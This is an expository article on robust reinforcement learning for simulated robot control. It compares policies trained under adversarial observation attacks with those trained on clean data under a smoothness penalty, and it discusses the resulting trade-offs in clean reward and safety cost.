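# Robust control policies trained with and without adversarial data: the cost in clean reward and the risk of online attacks

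## Robust control policies, clean reward and adversarial data

A control policy is a rule that turns what a machine senses into what its motors do next. Reinforcement learning finds such rules by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward signal scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A policy found this way can be both very good and very brittle. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated running robot to an average of 7,117 points per episode. They then added an adversary, a procedure that chooses disturbances to harm the agent, and let it shift each of the robot's sensor readings by a small bounded amount. With these shifts, the same policy averaged −660 because the robot ran the wrong way.

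Robust reinforcement learning aims to train policies that still perform well under such disturbances. Researchers use two main approaches. Some let an adversary disturb the robot while it gathers the experience it learns from. Others gather experience without an adversary and change the training objective to make the policy less sensitive to disturbances. With either approach, the robust policy may perform worse than an ordinary one when there are no disturbances.

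### A walking robot as a decision process

A simulated two-legged robot learning to walk forward reads its joint angles and speeds many times a second and sets a torque at each joint. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$ (all possible readings), a set of actions $A$ (the torques), transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $R$ (here mostly forward speed), a distribution $\rho_0$ of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

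A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, and training tries to make the expected return large:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation for a robot that starts in state $s$, and the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ also fixes the first action $a$. A critic is a neural network that estimates either function.

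Most experiments in this field run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a standard set of robot tasks. The state has 11 numbers for the one-legged Hopper, 17 for the two-legged Walker2d, 17 for HalfCheetah and 111 for the four-legged Ant. The most common training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy, improves the policy on that batch while clipping the objective to discourage large changes, and then collects a fresh batch. PPO is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns from data collected by the current policy. An off-policy method can also learn from transitions that an older or different policy produced, so it stores them in a buffer and reuses them many times. Off-policy methods usually need less interaction with the environment, which is important when training on a real robot.

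### What the adversary may change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the model that most of the later work uses, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Its adversary touches only what the robot perceives. At each step the environment is in a true state $s$, and the adversary replaces the robot's reading with some $\nu(s)$ from the set

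$$B_\epsilon(s)=\{\hat{s}:\ \|\hat{s}-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

so no single number in the reading moves by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The policy acts on the false reading, $a\sim\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$. The physics carries on from the true state, with the next state drawn from $P(\cdot|s,a)$. Suppose the walker leans forward by two degrees and the adversary shows it one. The lean is still two degrees, but the walker now corrects for half of it. The usual budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, all on normalised readings.

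Other kinds of disturbance need other models. An adversary on actions alters the commanded torque before it reaches the joint. An adversary on dynamics changes properties such as the robot's mass or the floor's friction. The classical robust Markov decision process covers changes in dynamics by assuming the worst transition probabilities in an allowed set, but the agent still sees the true state. A policy that copes with a slippery floor may therefore still fail when it receives a false joint angle. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) treats these lines of work separately and does not compare its method with those built for action or dynamics disturbances, because the problem settings differ.

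False readings are also harder to learn against, in a precise sense. Hold the policy fixed, and the worst adversary is well defined. Its value function satisfies a Bellman equation, a recursion that ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

If the adversary is fixed, an agent facing a dynamics disturbance still has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve. With false readings, as Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out, the process becomes partially observable, so the agent cannot be sure of the state and does better if it remembers past readings. The problem is harder still when neither the policy nor the adversary is fixed. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that a memoryless policy that is best in every state need not exist, and give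 a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attack earns no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns some.

### Clean return, robust return and degradation

The clean return of a policy is $J(\pi)$, the return it earns when nothing is attacking it. Papers also call it natural or nominal return. The robust return is what the same policy earns under a stated attack $\nu$, written $J(\pi\circ\nu)$. The worst case is the lowest robust return over all allowed attacks, $\min_\nu J(\pi\circ\nu)$. Relative degradation is the share of clean return that the attack removes:

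$$\Delta(\pi,\nu)=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi\circ\nu)}{|J(\pi)|}$$

Result tables normally add up rewards over an episode without discounting. By that measure, a hypothetical walker that earns 4 points a step for 1,000 steps when undisturbed has a clean return of 4,000. Under a certain attack with $\epsilon=0.05$, it earns 3 points a step and falls over after 800 steps. Its robust return is therefore 2,400, and its relative degradation is $(4{,}000-2{,}400)/4{,}000$, or 40%. Its worst-case return is unknown but can be no higher than 2,400.

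Degradation can exceed 100%. The running robot whose return fell from 7,117 to −660 lost about 109% of its clean return. Low degradation can also make a bad policy look good. A walker that scores 1,000 points whatever the adversary does has zero degradation, but it still scores lower than the invented walker both with and without the attack. A degradation figure therefore means little without the clean return.

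### The attacks used as tests

Nobody can try every allowed attack, so papers test a finished policy against a standard handful.

- Random noise shifts the readings at random within the budget, with no aim.
- The critic-based attack uses a value estimate to look for a false reading that leads the policy to a poor action.
- Maximum action difference (MAD) looks for the false reading that changes the policy's action most, whether or not the change does harm.
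- Robust SARSA trains a new critic for the finished policy, one that small changes of action do not easily mislead, and then proceeds as the critic-based attack does.
- SA-RL trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to choose the false readings, and pays it the negative of the robot's reward.
- PA-AD splits that job in two: a learned part decides which way to push the robot's action, and a calculation finds a reading that pushes it that way.

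The learned adversary of the 2021 paper was later named SA-RL. Unlike PA-AD, it needs no access to the policy's internals. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which introduced PA-AD, reports that PA-AD beats SA-RL in most MuJoCo tests, with the widest margin on Ant, where the state is large.

How robust a policy looks depends heavily on which of these attacks one runs. In the 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, one robustly trained Walker2d policy scored 4,867 under random noise, 3,808 under Robust SARSA and 2,908 under the learned adversary, all with the same budget. It is therefore safer to run many attacks and report the lowest result. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) takes this further than any earlier work, using 2,328 separately configured attackers for each method and robot, which took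 about 1,382 CPU-hours each time. Its results do not support a fixed ranking of the attacks. Robust SARSA, the oldest of the three it used, gave the lowest return for 13 of the 24 policies, SA-RL for eight and PA-AD for three, though often by small margins. All 24 policies came from methods that do not attack the agent in training, and the selection of policies for the full test had already used Robust SARSA, so the count may not carry over to other policies, but it is still a good reason to distrust a robustness figure based on a single attack.

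### Safety cost counted apart from reward

Return is the wrong measure for some failures. A robot that runs faster than its speed limit may earn more reward for it, and a penalty folded into the reward lets the training algorithm trade violations for speed. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It adds a cost function $c$, which is positive when the robot breaks a safety limit, and a threshold $\kappa$ on expected total cost:

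$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\kappa$$

Here $J_r$ is the return in reward and $J_c$ is the same sum over costs. A common way to solve the problem is to maximise $J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-\kappa)$ while adjusting the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ during training. It increases while the policy violates the constraint and decreases while the policy satisfies it.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that an attack can make a policy much less safe while raising its reward. One of their tasks rewards a simulated car for driving fast between two boundaries and assigns a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. A policy trained with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier earned a reward of 561 at a cost of 0.16. When they attacked it with false readings chosen to raise its reward,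 the reward rose to 625 and the cost to 184. Anyone who watched only the reward would have thought the car was doing unusually well. An attack that is effective at lowering reward can also be a weak test of safety. The MAD attack cut reward but often failed to raise cost, perhaps because an agent that performs badly stays away from the risky places.

### Where the adversary enters

So far, the adversary has appeared only in tests run after training. The training methods differ in where, if anywhere, they introduce an adversary before training ends.

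The adversary can act during data collection, altering the walker's readings at every step of training. The walker acts on the altered readings, and the algorithm records what follows. If a false reading makes the walker lean too far, the walker really falls, and the fall goes into the data. Such data are called corrupted data, and gathering them is called online adversarial sampling. Liu and colleagues train their safe policies this way. They run the agent under attack, give the corrupted trajectories to an otherwise ordinary safe-learning algorithm, update the adversary and repeat. In alternating training, the adversary is also a learning agent and takes turns with the walker. The trainer corrupts the data deliberately to harden the policy, whereas in poisoning an outsider tampers with training to spoil the result.

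Alternatively, the adversary can enter only in the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimises. The walker acts only on true readings, so the algorithm stores benign data, meaning trajectories without any attack on the agent. At the update, the algorithm takes a stored state $s$ and finds the reading within $\epsilon$ of it that would change the policy's action most. A robustness penalty in the loss increases with the size of that change.

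Such a calculation can look much further ahead than one step. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, train an extra critic $\underline{Q}$ to estimate the long-run return under the worst attack. For a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the critic's target is

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')$$

where $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some allowed false reading at $s'$ could draw from the policy. The minimum supposes an attack at the next step. The estimate $\underline{Q}(s',a')$ already contains the same supposition about the step after, and so on down the line. With exact sets and values, repeating this update converges to the policy's true worst-case value. In practice the method uses bounds on the network's output, which may make the set too large and the estimate too pessimistic.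 So the method computes a worst case at every update and still uses only benign data. The catch is that the critic may have to judge states that an attacked walker would reach and an unattacked one seldom visits.

Finally, the adversary can enter nowhere. Plain PPO is the usual example, and whatever robustness its policies have is a by-product.

The literature uses the term "adversarial training" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues use it for learning from corrupted trajectories, while Liang and colleagues use it in the title of a paper about training without attacking the agent. Andam and colleagues use clearer terms, "attack-driven" and "regularization-based". A year after the paper on corrupted trajectories, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data*, described a method that needs only "benign training data without attacking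 the agent". In the strict sense, an adversarially trained policy is one trained on corrupted data, even if its loss also contains a robustness penalty. A robust policy is non-adversarially trained if it learns only from benign data, even if its loss includes worst-case calculations.

Whether a method trains on corrupted data is also separate from how much data it needs. Adding random noise to the readings during training corrupts every trajectory but requires no extra interaction steps. A learned adversary that trains in turns with the agent does add steps, which Nakanishi and colleagues avoid by calculating the adversary from the agent's value estimates.

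## The case for training a policy while it is under attack

A walker that has learned to walk seldom falls, so its training data contain few examples of what would make it fall. Researchers who train policies under attack see this as the main weakness of ordinary training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) addresses it by training a second agent to make the first one fail. In this method, called RARL, the two agents take turns learning, and the robust policy learns from the disturbances the other agent causes. Later work adopted this basic design.

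### Forces that find the bad trajectories

Pinto and colleagues wanted policies that would keep working when moved from a simulator to a real machine, or from carpet to ice. Varying friction, mass and other properties during training could not cover every possible change, so they treated each difference between training and deployment as an unexpected force. Higher friction, for example, acts on a moving foot like a push in the opposite direction. A policy that can handle every push of a given size should therefore also handle many changes in friction and mass that were not part of its training.

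Most random pushes do little harm, so the difficulty is to find the ones that matter. The quantity that Pinto and colleagues set out to raise is the conditional value at risk, which is the average return in the worst share $\alpha$ of conditions:

$$\rho_{RC}=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\mid\rho\le Q_\alpha(\rho)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the return under randomly drawn conditions and $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is its $\alpha$-quantile. With $\alpha=0.1$, the average covers the worst tenth of returns. One way to train on that tenth is to draw many masses and frictions and discard the best nine out of every ten trajectories. RARL instead uses an adversary whose reward is the negative of the walker's. Once the adversary is effective, most of the trajectories it produces are bad for the walker. The limit on the adversary's force plays the role of $\alpha$, because a stronger adversary produces worse trajectories.

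The experiments covered five MuJoCo tasks. The adversary pushed on both feet of Walker2d, the foot of Hopper, the torso and feet of HalfCheetah, the middle of a three-link swimmer, and a pendulum that the agent had to balance on a moving cart. In the pendulum task, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright. The cart then had to go even faster or drop the pole, whereas a push the other way would have let it slow down and recover.

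For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an adversary (RARL) and 50 without, each from a different random starting point. On the four locomotion tasks, the RARL policies had a higher average return even when nothing disturbed them. Results for the best single policies were more mixed. RARL's best was ahead on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), slightly behind on Swimmer (354 against 358) and Hopper (3,590 against 3,614), and level on the pendulum. In later work on false readings, however, training under attack has often lowered clean return. RARL's policies also kept more of their reward when the robot's mass or the floor's friction was changed. This result is more persuasive because neither property had been varied in training.

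Pinto and colleagues also warned that the adversary can be too strong. Very large forces bias the sample of trajectories and make learning unstable, and in the extreme case the adversary can always prevent success, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. With no force, RARL is ordinary training. The useful range lies between these extremes, and the method has no rule for finding it.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also warns that an agent trained against a fixed adversary could learn to beat only that adversary, so RARL keeps training the adversary too. A single adversary still has only one style of attack at a time, so a natural extension is to train a population of adversaries and draw a different one for each episode.

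### Two bridges in fog

RARL's adversary can knock a robot over, whereas an adversary that only falsifies readings can do damage only through the robot's own actions. The main argument for training under attack is that smooth outputs don't make a policy safe from this second kind of adversary. A small change in the reading may produce only a small change in the action, but the harm that follows depends on where the robot is.

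Suppose a robot has to cross a river and can choose between two bridges. The short one leaves 15 cm to spare on either side of the robot's path, and the long one leaves a metre. Crossing the short bridge earns 100 points, while crossing the long one earns 90 because it takes more time. In clear weather, the short bridge is the better choice. In fog, an adversary can shift the robot's reading of its sideways position by up to 20 cm.

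At each step the robot corrects a fraction $k$ of the error it sees. If its true distance from the centre line is $y_t$ and the adversary always adds $\delta$ to the reading, then

$$y_{t+1}=y_t-k\,(y_t+\delta),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad y_t=-\delta\,\big[1-(1-k)^t\big]$$

for a robot that starts in the centre. A robot with $k=0.5$ changes its correction by 10 cm because of the false reading, and reaches the edge of the narrow bridge on the second step. A much smoother policy with $k=0.1$ changes its correction by only 2 cm. It goes over the edge on step 14. If the crossing takes 20 steps, both robots end up in the river, because both are heading for a point 20 cm off centre and the smoother one simply gets there later. One with $k=0.05$ would make it across, but it would also be slow to correct a real slip.

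All of these robots are safe on the wide bridge, so the robust choice is to give up 10 points and take the longer route. A penalty on changes of action gives the robot no reason to do this, because the penalty does not depend on where the action leads. Data from clear weather do not help either, because they include no falls from the narrow bridge. If an adversary attacks while the robot gathers its data, the robot does fall, the return from the narrow bridge drops, and ordinary reward-seeking leads it to choose the wide one.

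Zhang and colleagues showed that an attack can make a policy fail even when no neural network is involved. They stored the policy as a lookup table for a small grid containing a goal and some traps. Without an attack, the agent walked straight to the goal. When an adversary could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap. They call this the intrinsic weakness of a policy, as opposed to the weakness of the network that represents it. A policy with a memory of earlier readings avoided almost all of the harm, which fits their result that false readings make the world partially observable.

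Liang and colleagues accept this diagnosis. In their example, two routes lead home equally well until someone tampers with the readings, and then a tiny deviation on one leads to a bomb. Yet their remedy is the worst-case critic, which learns from benign data. Their argument therefore shows that robust training has to look many steps ahead, but it doesn't settle whether the training has to include attacks. Corrupted data add falls that actually happened, at least in the simulator, whereas a critic has to estimate them.

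### Taking turns with a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues built alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) on this argument. Like RARL, it trains the policy and the adversary in turns, but its adversary falsifies the policy's readings. For a walker, one round goes as follows.

1. Freeze the walker's policy and run it in the simulator. At each step the adversary sees the true state $s$ and outputs a shift $\Delta$. The algorithm clips $s+\Delta$ so that no number moves by more than $\epsilon$, and the walker acts on the result.
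2. Store the true state, the shift and the negative of the walker's reward, and use PPO to improve the adversary on these data.
3. Freeze the adversary and run both again. This time store the false readings, the walker's actions and its rewards, and use PPO to improve the walker.
4. Go back to the first step. In the experiments each side got one update per round.

In the third step, the walker's value estimates must also use the false readings. When Zhang and colleagues used the true states instead, performance got worse. They also gave some walkers an LSTM, a network that carries information from one time step to the next.

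Earlier researchers also trained agents on false readings, but their adversaries were weaker and the results were poor. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a Hopper agent trained against the critic-based attack scored 291 in its worst test, while one with no robust training scored 636. ATLA's adversary is stronger because it learns, over whole episodes, which shifts do the most damage.

The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under six kinds of attack. The main competing method is SA-PPO, a 2020 version of PPO that trains on benign data with a robustness penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness.

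| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

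Combining the adversary, memory and the penalty gives the best attacked return on every robot, and these were the best results at the time. But not all of the gain comes from the adversary. ATLA with an ordinary network has a lower attacked return than SA-PPO, which uses the penalty alone, on all four robots. (Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA wins on Hopper and Walker2d, which does not match their own table.) Memory alone is no defence, since a PPO agent with an LSTM and no adversary scored −886 on HalfCheetah in its worst test. Memory and the adversary together do better than the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d and worse on the other two robots.

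The smoothness penalty adds a great deal to ATLA with memory on Ant but almost nothing on Walker2d. Nakanishi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own method, which also trains the agent against a learned adversary, and suggest two reasons. Ant's state and attack budget are both large, so an agent without some smoothness may be unable to counter the adversary at all. The adversary may also need that smoothness, because it learns through the agent's policy and a policy that isn't smooth gives it poor guidance. If so, smoothness and training under attack complement each other, at least for complicated robots.

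Zhang and colleagues also repeatedly raised the weight of SA-PPO's penalty on Hopper to test whether enough smoothness could replace training against an adversary. SA-PPO never matched ATLA's return under attack, and at the highest weight its clean return had dropped to 1,436. We would expect this if Hopper has its own narrow bridges, but the experiment covers only one robot and one kind of penalty.

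### A smaller job for the adversary

ATLA's adversary has to learn a shift for every number in the state, so for Ant it needs 111 outputs at each step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reduces this number by using the fact that a false reading matters only through the action it causes. Ant has eight motors, so an adversary whose outputs describe actions needs only eight.

PA-AD gives this smaller problem to a learned part called the director. The director looks at the true state and names a harmful target action $\hat a$. A second part, the actor, does no learning. It searches the allowed readings for the one that brings the walker's action closest to the target:

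$$\tilde s=\arg\min_{s'\in B_\epsilon(s)}\|\pi(s')-\hat a\|$$

The walker acts on $\tilde s$, and the director receives the negative of the walker's reward. The director can choose an action for the walker, such as straightening its knee at the wrong moment, without finding the joint readings that would cause it. The actor computes those readings from the policy network.

In principle, splitting the adversary into a director and an actor does not weaken it. The paper proves that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, some worst possible adversary always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction. A director that chooses the direction optimally is therefore enough to produce an optimal adversary. The actor needs access to the policy's internals, which a trainer always has.

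PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as its adversary. The next table, from the same paper, again shows clean return and lowest attacked return, but the test attacks now include PA-AD. "ATLA" here means the version with memory and penalty.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,449 / 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,178 / 2,248 |
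| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,289 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,359 / 220 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

PA-ATLA has the highest attacked return throughout, and a higher clean return than ATLA. This is fair evidence that training against a better adversary makes a better policy. But ATLA's Ant policy also seemed safe, with an attacked return of 3,765, until a stronger attack reduced it to 220. As Pinto and colleagues feared, a policy trained against one adversary may have learned mostly about that adversary. Liang and colleagues suspect the same of PA-ATLA's Walker2d policy, which learned to hop on one leg. The attack that hurt PA-ATLA's Hopper policy most was SA-RL, which it had not trained against.

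### Keeping within a safety limit

When a robot has a separate safety limit, an adversary can do better by raising the robot's reward than by making it perform badly. The attack on Liu and colleagues' simulated car raised its reward. A short proof by contradiction shows why this leads to unsafe behaviour. Suppose a policy has the highest return of all those that respect the cost threshold $\kappa$, and false readings make it earn more. If its behaviour under attack still respected the threshold, that behaviour would be a permitted policy with a higher return than the best permitted one, which is impossible. The attacked policy must therefore be breaking the limit.

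Liu and colleagues call policies that earn more than the best safe one "tempting". Their attacks use two critics, $Q_r$ for long-run reward and $Q_c$ for long-run cost, and search the allowed readings for

$$\nu_{\mathrm{MR}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big],\qquad
\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

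The maximum-reward attack (MR) pushes the agent toward unsafe behavior that earns more reward, and the maximum-cost attack (MC) pushes it directly toward a violation. An optimal policy is vulnerable to both. Whenever exceeding the safety limit would earn more reward, the best safe policy operates exactly at that limit, so it has no margin for error.

Their analysis also shows how little smoothness guarantees over a long horizon. Let $L$ measure how quickly the policy's choice of action changes with the reading, $C_m$ the largest cost of one step, and $p_s$ the highest probability of entering an unsafe state from $s$. A single false reading at $s$ can then raise the expected cost by at most

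$$2L\epsilon\Big(p_sC_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the second term is $99\,C_m$. A policy has to be extremely smooth for the bound to give a useful guarantee, because a wrong action may lower the reward at many later steps.

Liu and colleagues' training method, ADV-PPOL, uses the maximum-cost (MC) or maximum-reward (MR) attack to corrupt the trajectories from which PPO with a Lagrange multiplier learns. The attack budget starts small and grows during training, since a strong attack early on could keep the agent from exploring. In theory, a policy that stays within the cost limit under the true MC attack stays within it under every attack of the same budget. This guarantee does not apply to the trained policies, because the attacks used in practice are approximations.

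The experiments used a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. The Run task is the one described earlier for the car, and the Circle task rewards a robot for following a circle larger than the safe region. The table shows the highest average safety cost under MC, MR and a version of the MAD attack that is applied only in risky states.

| Task | No robust training | Robustness penalty | Trained under MC | Trained under MR |
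|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.1 | 13.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 52.4 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 120.7 | 122.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 89.2 | 126.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 29.0 | 72.8 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 80.6 | 82.2 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

This result makes the strongest case for training on corrupted data. The penalty, adapted from SA-PPO, helped on two tasks and did worse than no penalty on the other four. Liu and colleagues also tried the penalty with their own MC and MR attacks, and the choice of attack does not seem to explain the difference. On Car-Circle the cost was still about 91 with MC in the penalty and 99 with MR, and on some tasks the agent failed to learn. Training on random noise did not help on Car-Run either, where the cost stayed at 184. The main reservation is that ADV-PPOL was tested against the same attacks it trained on. Policies trained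 under MR did hold up well against MC, which is some evidence that they had learned to resist more than the attack they trained on. They also earned less clean reward on every task.

Attacks on agents with safety limits can also succeed on physical robots. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks on a small wheeled robot that had learned to drive round an indoor track, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The attacker could not look inside the policy and worked from recorded drives. The attack altered the 130 numbers that the robot's software had extracted from the camera image and motion readings, and the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. Random changes of the same size did not drive it off the track in any of five runs. The policy had no robust training, so the experiment shows the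 need for a defence but does not test one.

### Keeping the adversary useful

Later work building on RARL has tried to direct the adversary toward the worst outcomes and to keep it from disrupting training. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a risk term for both the adversary and the agent, which encourages the adversary to explore dangerous regions and the agent to avoid them. The evaluation counted catastrophes separately from progress. Agents with the risk term coped better with both random and adversarial disturbances, and agents trained against an adversary coped better than those trained on random disturbances. The agents were deep Q-networks, which choose from a fixed list of actions, so the result may not transfer directly to robots that set continuous torques.

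Instability has proved harder to remove. The adversary keeps changing while the agent adapts to it, which makes the agent's value estimates fluctuate. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found this problem even in simple linear control tasks. Some remedies start with a weaker adversary and strengthen it later. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes others that add randomness to the adversary's updates to make training more stable and the agent less conservative.

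UACER changes the value estimates rather than the adversary. It gives each side several critics instead of one, so that an error in any single critic matters less. It treats disagreement among the critics optimistically early in training, which encourages the agent to explore, and more cautiously later. Wu and colleagues report better performance and stability than earlier RARL methods on several MuJoCo tasks, including when they changed the properties of the robot or its surroundings. This makes RARL's design easier to use, but the agent still has to learn under attack.

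A disturbance can also enter between the policy's command and the motor. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) studies this case in continuous control. It assumes that the disturbance has the same strength at every step of an episode, and lists this as a limitation because real disturbances vary.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fixed strength is a mistake in training too, and they use a narrow bridge to explain why. If there is another way across, strong attacks near the bridge teach the agent to avoid it. If there is no other way, the same attacks make the task impossible and the agent learns nothing. They therefore limit the attack at each state by how much return it leaves within reach. For some chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the best achievable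 value under the attack must be at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

where $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the best value without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best value under the strongest one. On the narrow bridge of the earlier example these are 100 and 0, so with $\alpha=0.3$ the adversary must leave at least 30 points attainable. The wide bridge is worth 90 either way, and the robot still learns to prefer it. If a flood carried the wide bridge off, the robot could go on learning to cross the narrow one for its 30 points, where a full-strength attack would have taught it to stay at home.

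In a small grid world with attacks on the dynamics, a standard robust method became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the version with $\alpha=0.3$ reached it. For larger problems nobody knows the two values in advance, so a critic has to estimate how strong an attack each state can tolerate. Schott and colleagues report that policies trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ withstood a wide range of attack strengths, kept their clean performance, and did better than policies trained at a fixed or randomly chosen strength.

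## The case for collecting only clean data and penalising fragility

Training can leave the walker undisturbed while it collects data and account for the adversary only in the loss. If the walker's actions hardly change across all allowed readings, an adversary can do little harm by altering those readings. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about how much return this protects, and later methods have built on it.

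### From changed actions to lost return

The theorem measures a change of action by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which runs from 0 for two identical probability distributions to 1 for two that do not overlap at all. It is also the smallest chance that two draws, one from each distribution, will differ if we match them up as closely as possible. So if a false reading shifts the distribution of the walker's torques by 0.2, the walker does something different about one time in five. With a constant that Andam and colleagues corrected in 2026, the bound is

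$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\ \le\ \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi^{wc}$ is the policy as it behaves under the worst allowed adversary, and $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the walker visits when nothing attacks it.

The constant is large because the bound relies on a very pessimistic assumption. Once an attack has changed a single action, the walker may end up in a state it would never otherwise have reached, and it is then assumed to lose as much reward as possible at every later step. This loss is $2\max|R|$ per step, or $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The change can come at any step, and summing the discounted chances gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

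The original constant, $2\big[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]\max|R|$, is slightly too small. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, it gives 19,802 instead of 20,000. The 2026 version makes a more useful change to the states used in the bound. The 2020 theorem used the largest change of action over all possible states, which nobody can compute for a walking robot, while the training code summed the changes at recorded states. Andam and colleagues prove that the average over states from clean running is enough for a valid bound, so the theory now matches the code.

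### A bound of 4,000 on a gap of at most 200

A PPO policy for a robot usually draws each torque from a normal (Gaussian) distribution whose mean comes from the network. Take a single motor with a standard deviation of 0.5, and suppose that the worst false reading moves the mean by 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, is then

$$D_{KL}=\frac{0.2^2}{2\times0.5^2}=0.08$$

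Total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, which here is 0.2. Its exact value is about 0.16, but the KL formula is much easier to use in training. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on lost return is $20{,}000\times0.2=4{,}000$.

But with those rewards every policy earns between −100 and 100, so the gap can never exceed 200, and the bound is twenty times that. To bring the bound below 200, the total variation would have to be under 0.01, which means that no false reading could move the mean by more than about 0.01. The robot would then have trouble balancing, because it would barely respond to its readings.

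The theorem still supports the general idea, since a smaller change of action gives a lower ceiling on the loss. It gives no help with how much smoothness to buy. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues add the following penalty to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a weight $\kappa$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)$$

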